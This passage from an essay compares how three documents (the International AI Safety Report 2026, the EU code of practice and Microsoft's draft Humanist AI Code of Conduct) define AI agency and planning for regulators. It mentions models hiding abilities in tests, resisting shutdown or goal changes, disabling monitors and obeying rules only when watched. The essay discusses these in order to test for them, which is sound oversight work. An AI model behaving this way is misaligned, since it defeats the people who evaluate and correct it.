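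A pass is most informative when the tests show that a model lacks an ability, the testers made a serious effort to bring that ability out, and the model had no reason to hide it. The result applies only to that model with the tools it had during the tests. A developer who later adds memory or access to more computers should repeat the tests, since the new system might carry out plans that the tested one could not.

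### Agency in official and company documents

Rules need words that inspectors and companies can apply in the same way. Three prominent documents use different ones.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines an AI agent partly by its behaviour, such as using tools and handling complex tasks, and partly by its deployment with little or no human supervision. The same model could count as an agent when it runs commands freely but not when a person has to approve each one. An inspector can easily check who approves commands, but it is harder to judge whether the approval amounts to real supervision. A company could escape the definition by paying someone to approve 500 commands with a single click. This vagueness does little harm in the report, which summarises scientific evidence and doesn't impose duties, but it would be a serious weakness in a law.

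In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's safety chapter lists possible sources of serious risk that developers of the most advanced models should consider. These include abilities such as acting autonomously and planning over long periods, tendencies such as seeking power or resisting changes to goals, and features of deployment such as access to tools and the level of human oversight. The list overlaps substantially with Carlsmith's criterion, but the code doesn't set a level of planning ability above which a model is considered dangerous.

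A developer's duty to assess these risks also doesn't depend on whether its model plans. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. A regulator can estimate that number from a company's records without defining planning. The threshold is a crude measure of danger, since a smaller model may plan better than a larger one, but it only determines which models need closer examination. The regulator can then check whether the developer tested for planning and whether the tests were adequate.

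Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct takes a third approach by setting rules for how models should behave. As THE Journal reported in September 2026, the draft gives human control priority over a model's capability, autonomy and completion of its task. A model has to accept being shut down, and if it can't finish a task within the rules, it should let the task fail. Microsoft was not yet using the draft in training, but intended a revised version to guide development from 2027.

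These rules apply regardless of why a model misbehaves. An agent that disables a monitor out of habit breaks them, as does one that predicted the monitor would get in its way. The rules are also fairly easy to test, because an inspector can give an agent a task that is impossible without breaking one and see whether it reports failure. However, a strategic planner might follow the rules only while it expected an inspector to be watching, which is when knowing about planning matters most.

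| Document | What its wording relies on | Could a regulator apply it? |
|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Behaviour and deployment | In part; tools and approvals are easy to check, "complex" tasks and meaningful oversight are not |
| EU code of practice | Behaviour in tests, tendencies and deployment | Yes, as a list of what developers must examine; not as a measure of how much planning is too much |
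| Microsoft's draft code | Behaviour | Yes, for specific acts such as resisting shutdown; less reliably if the model recognises tests |

None of the three depends on a model's internal structure. This is sensible for now, because methods for finding plans inside a network are still unreliable, and a requirement to look for explicit search would miss planners that don't use it. A regulator who wanted to identify planners could ask developers to run revaluation tests on the finished product, including its tools and any other AI systems it works with. Developers might train a model to pass or fail published tests, so inspectors would need to keep some tests secret. The result would also depend on which changes the inspectors thought to try, so it would be a better reason for closer inspection than for an automatic ban.
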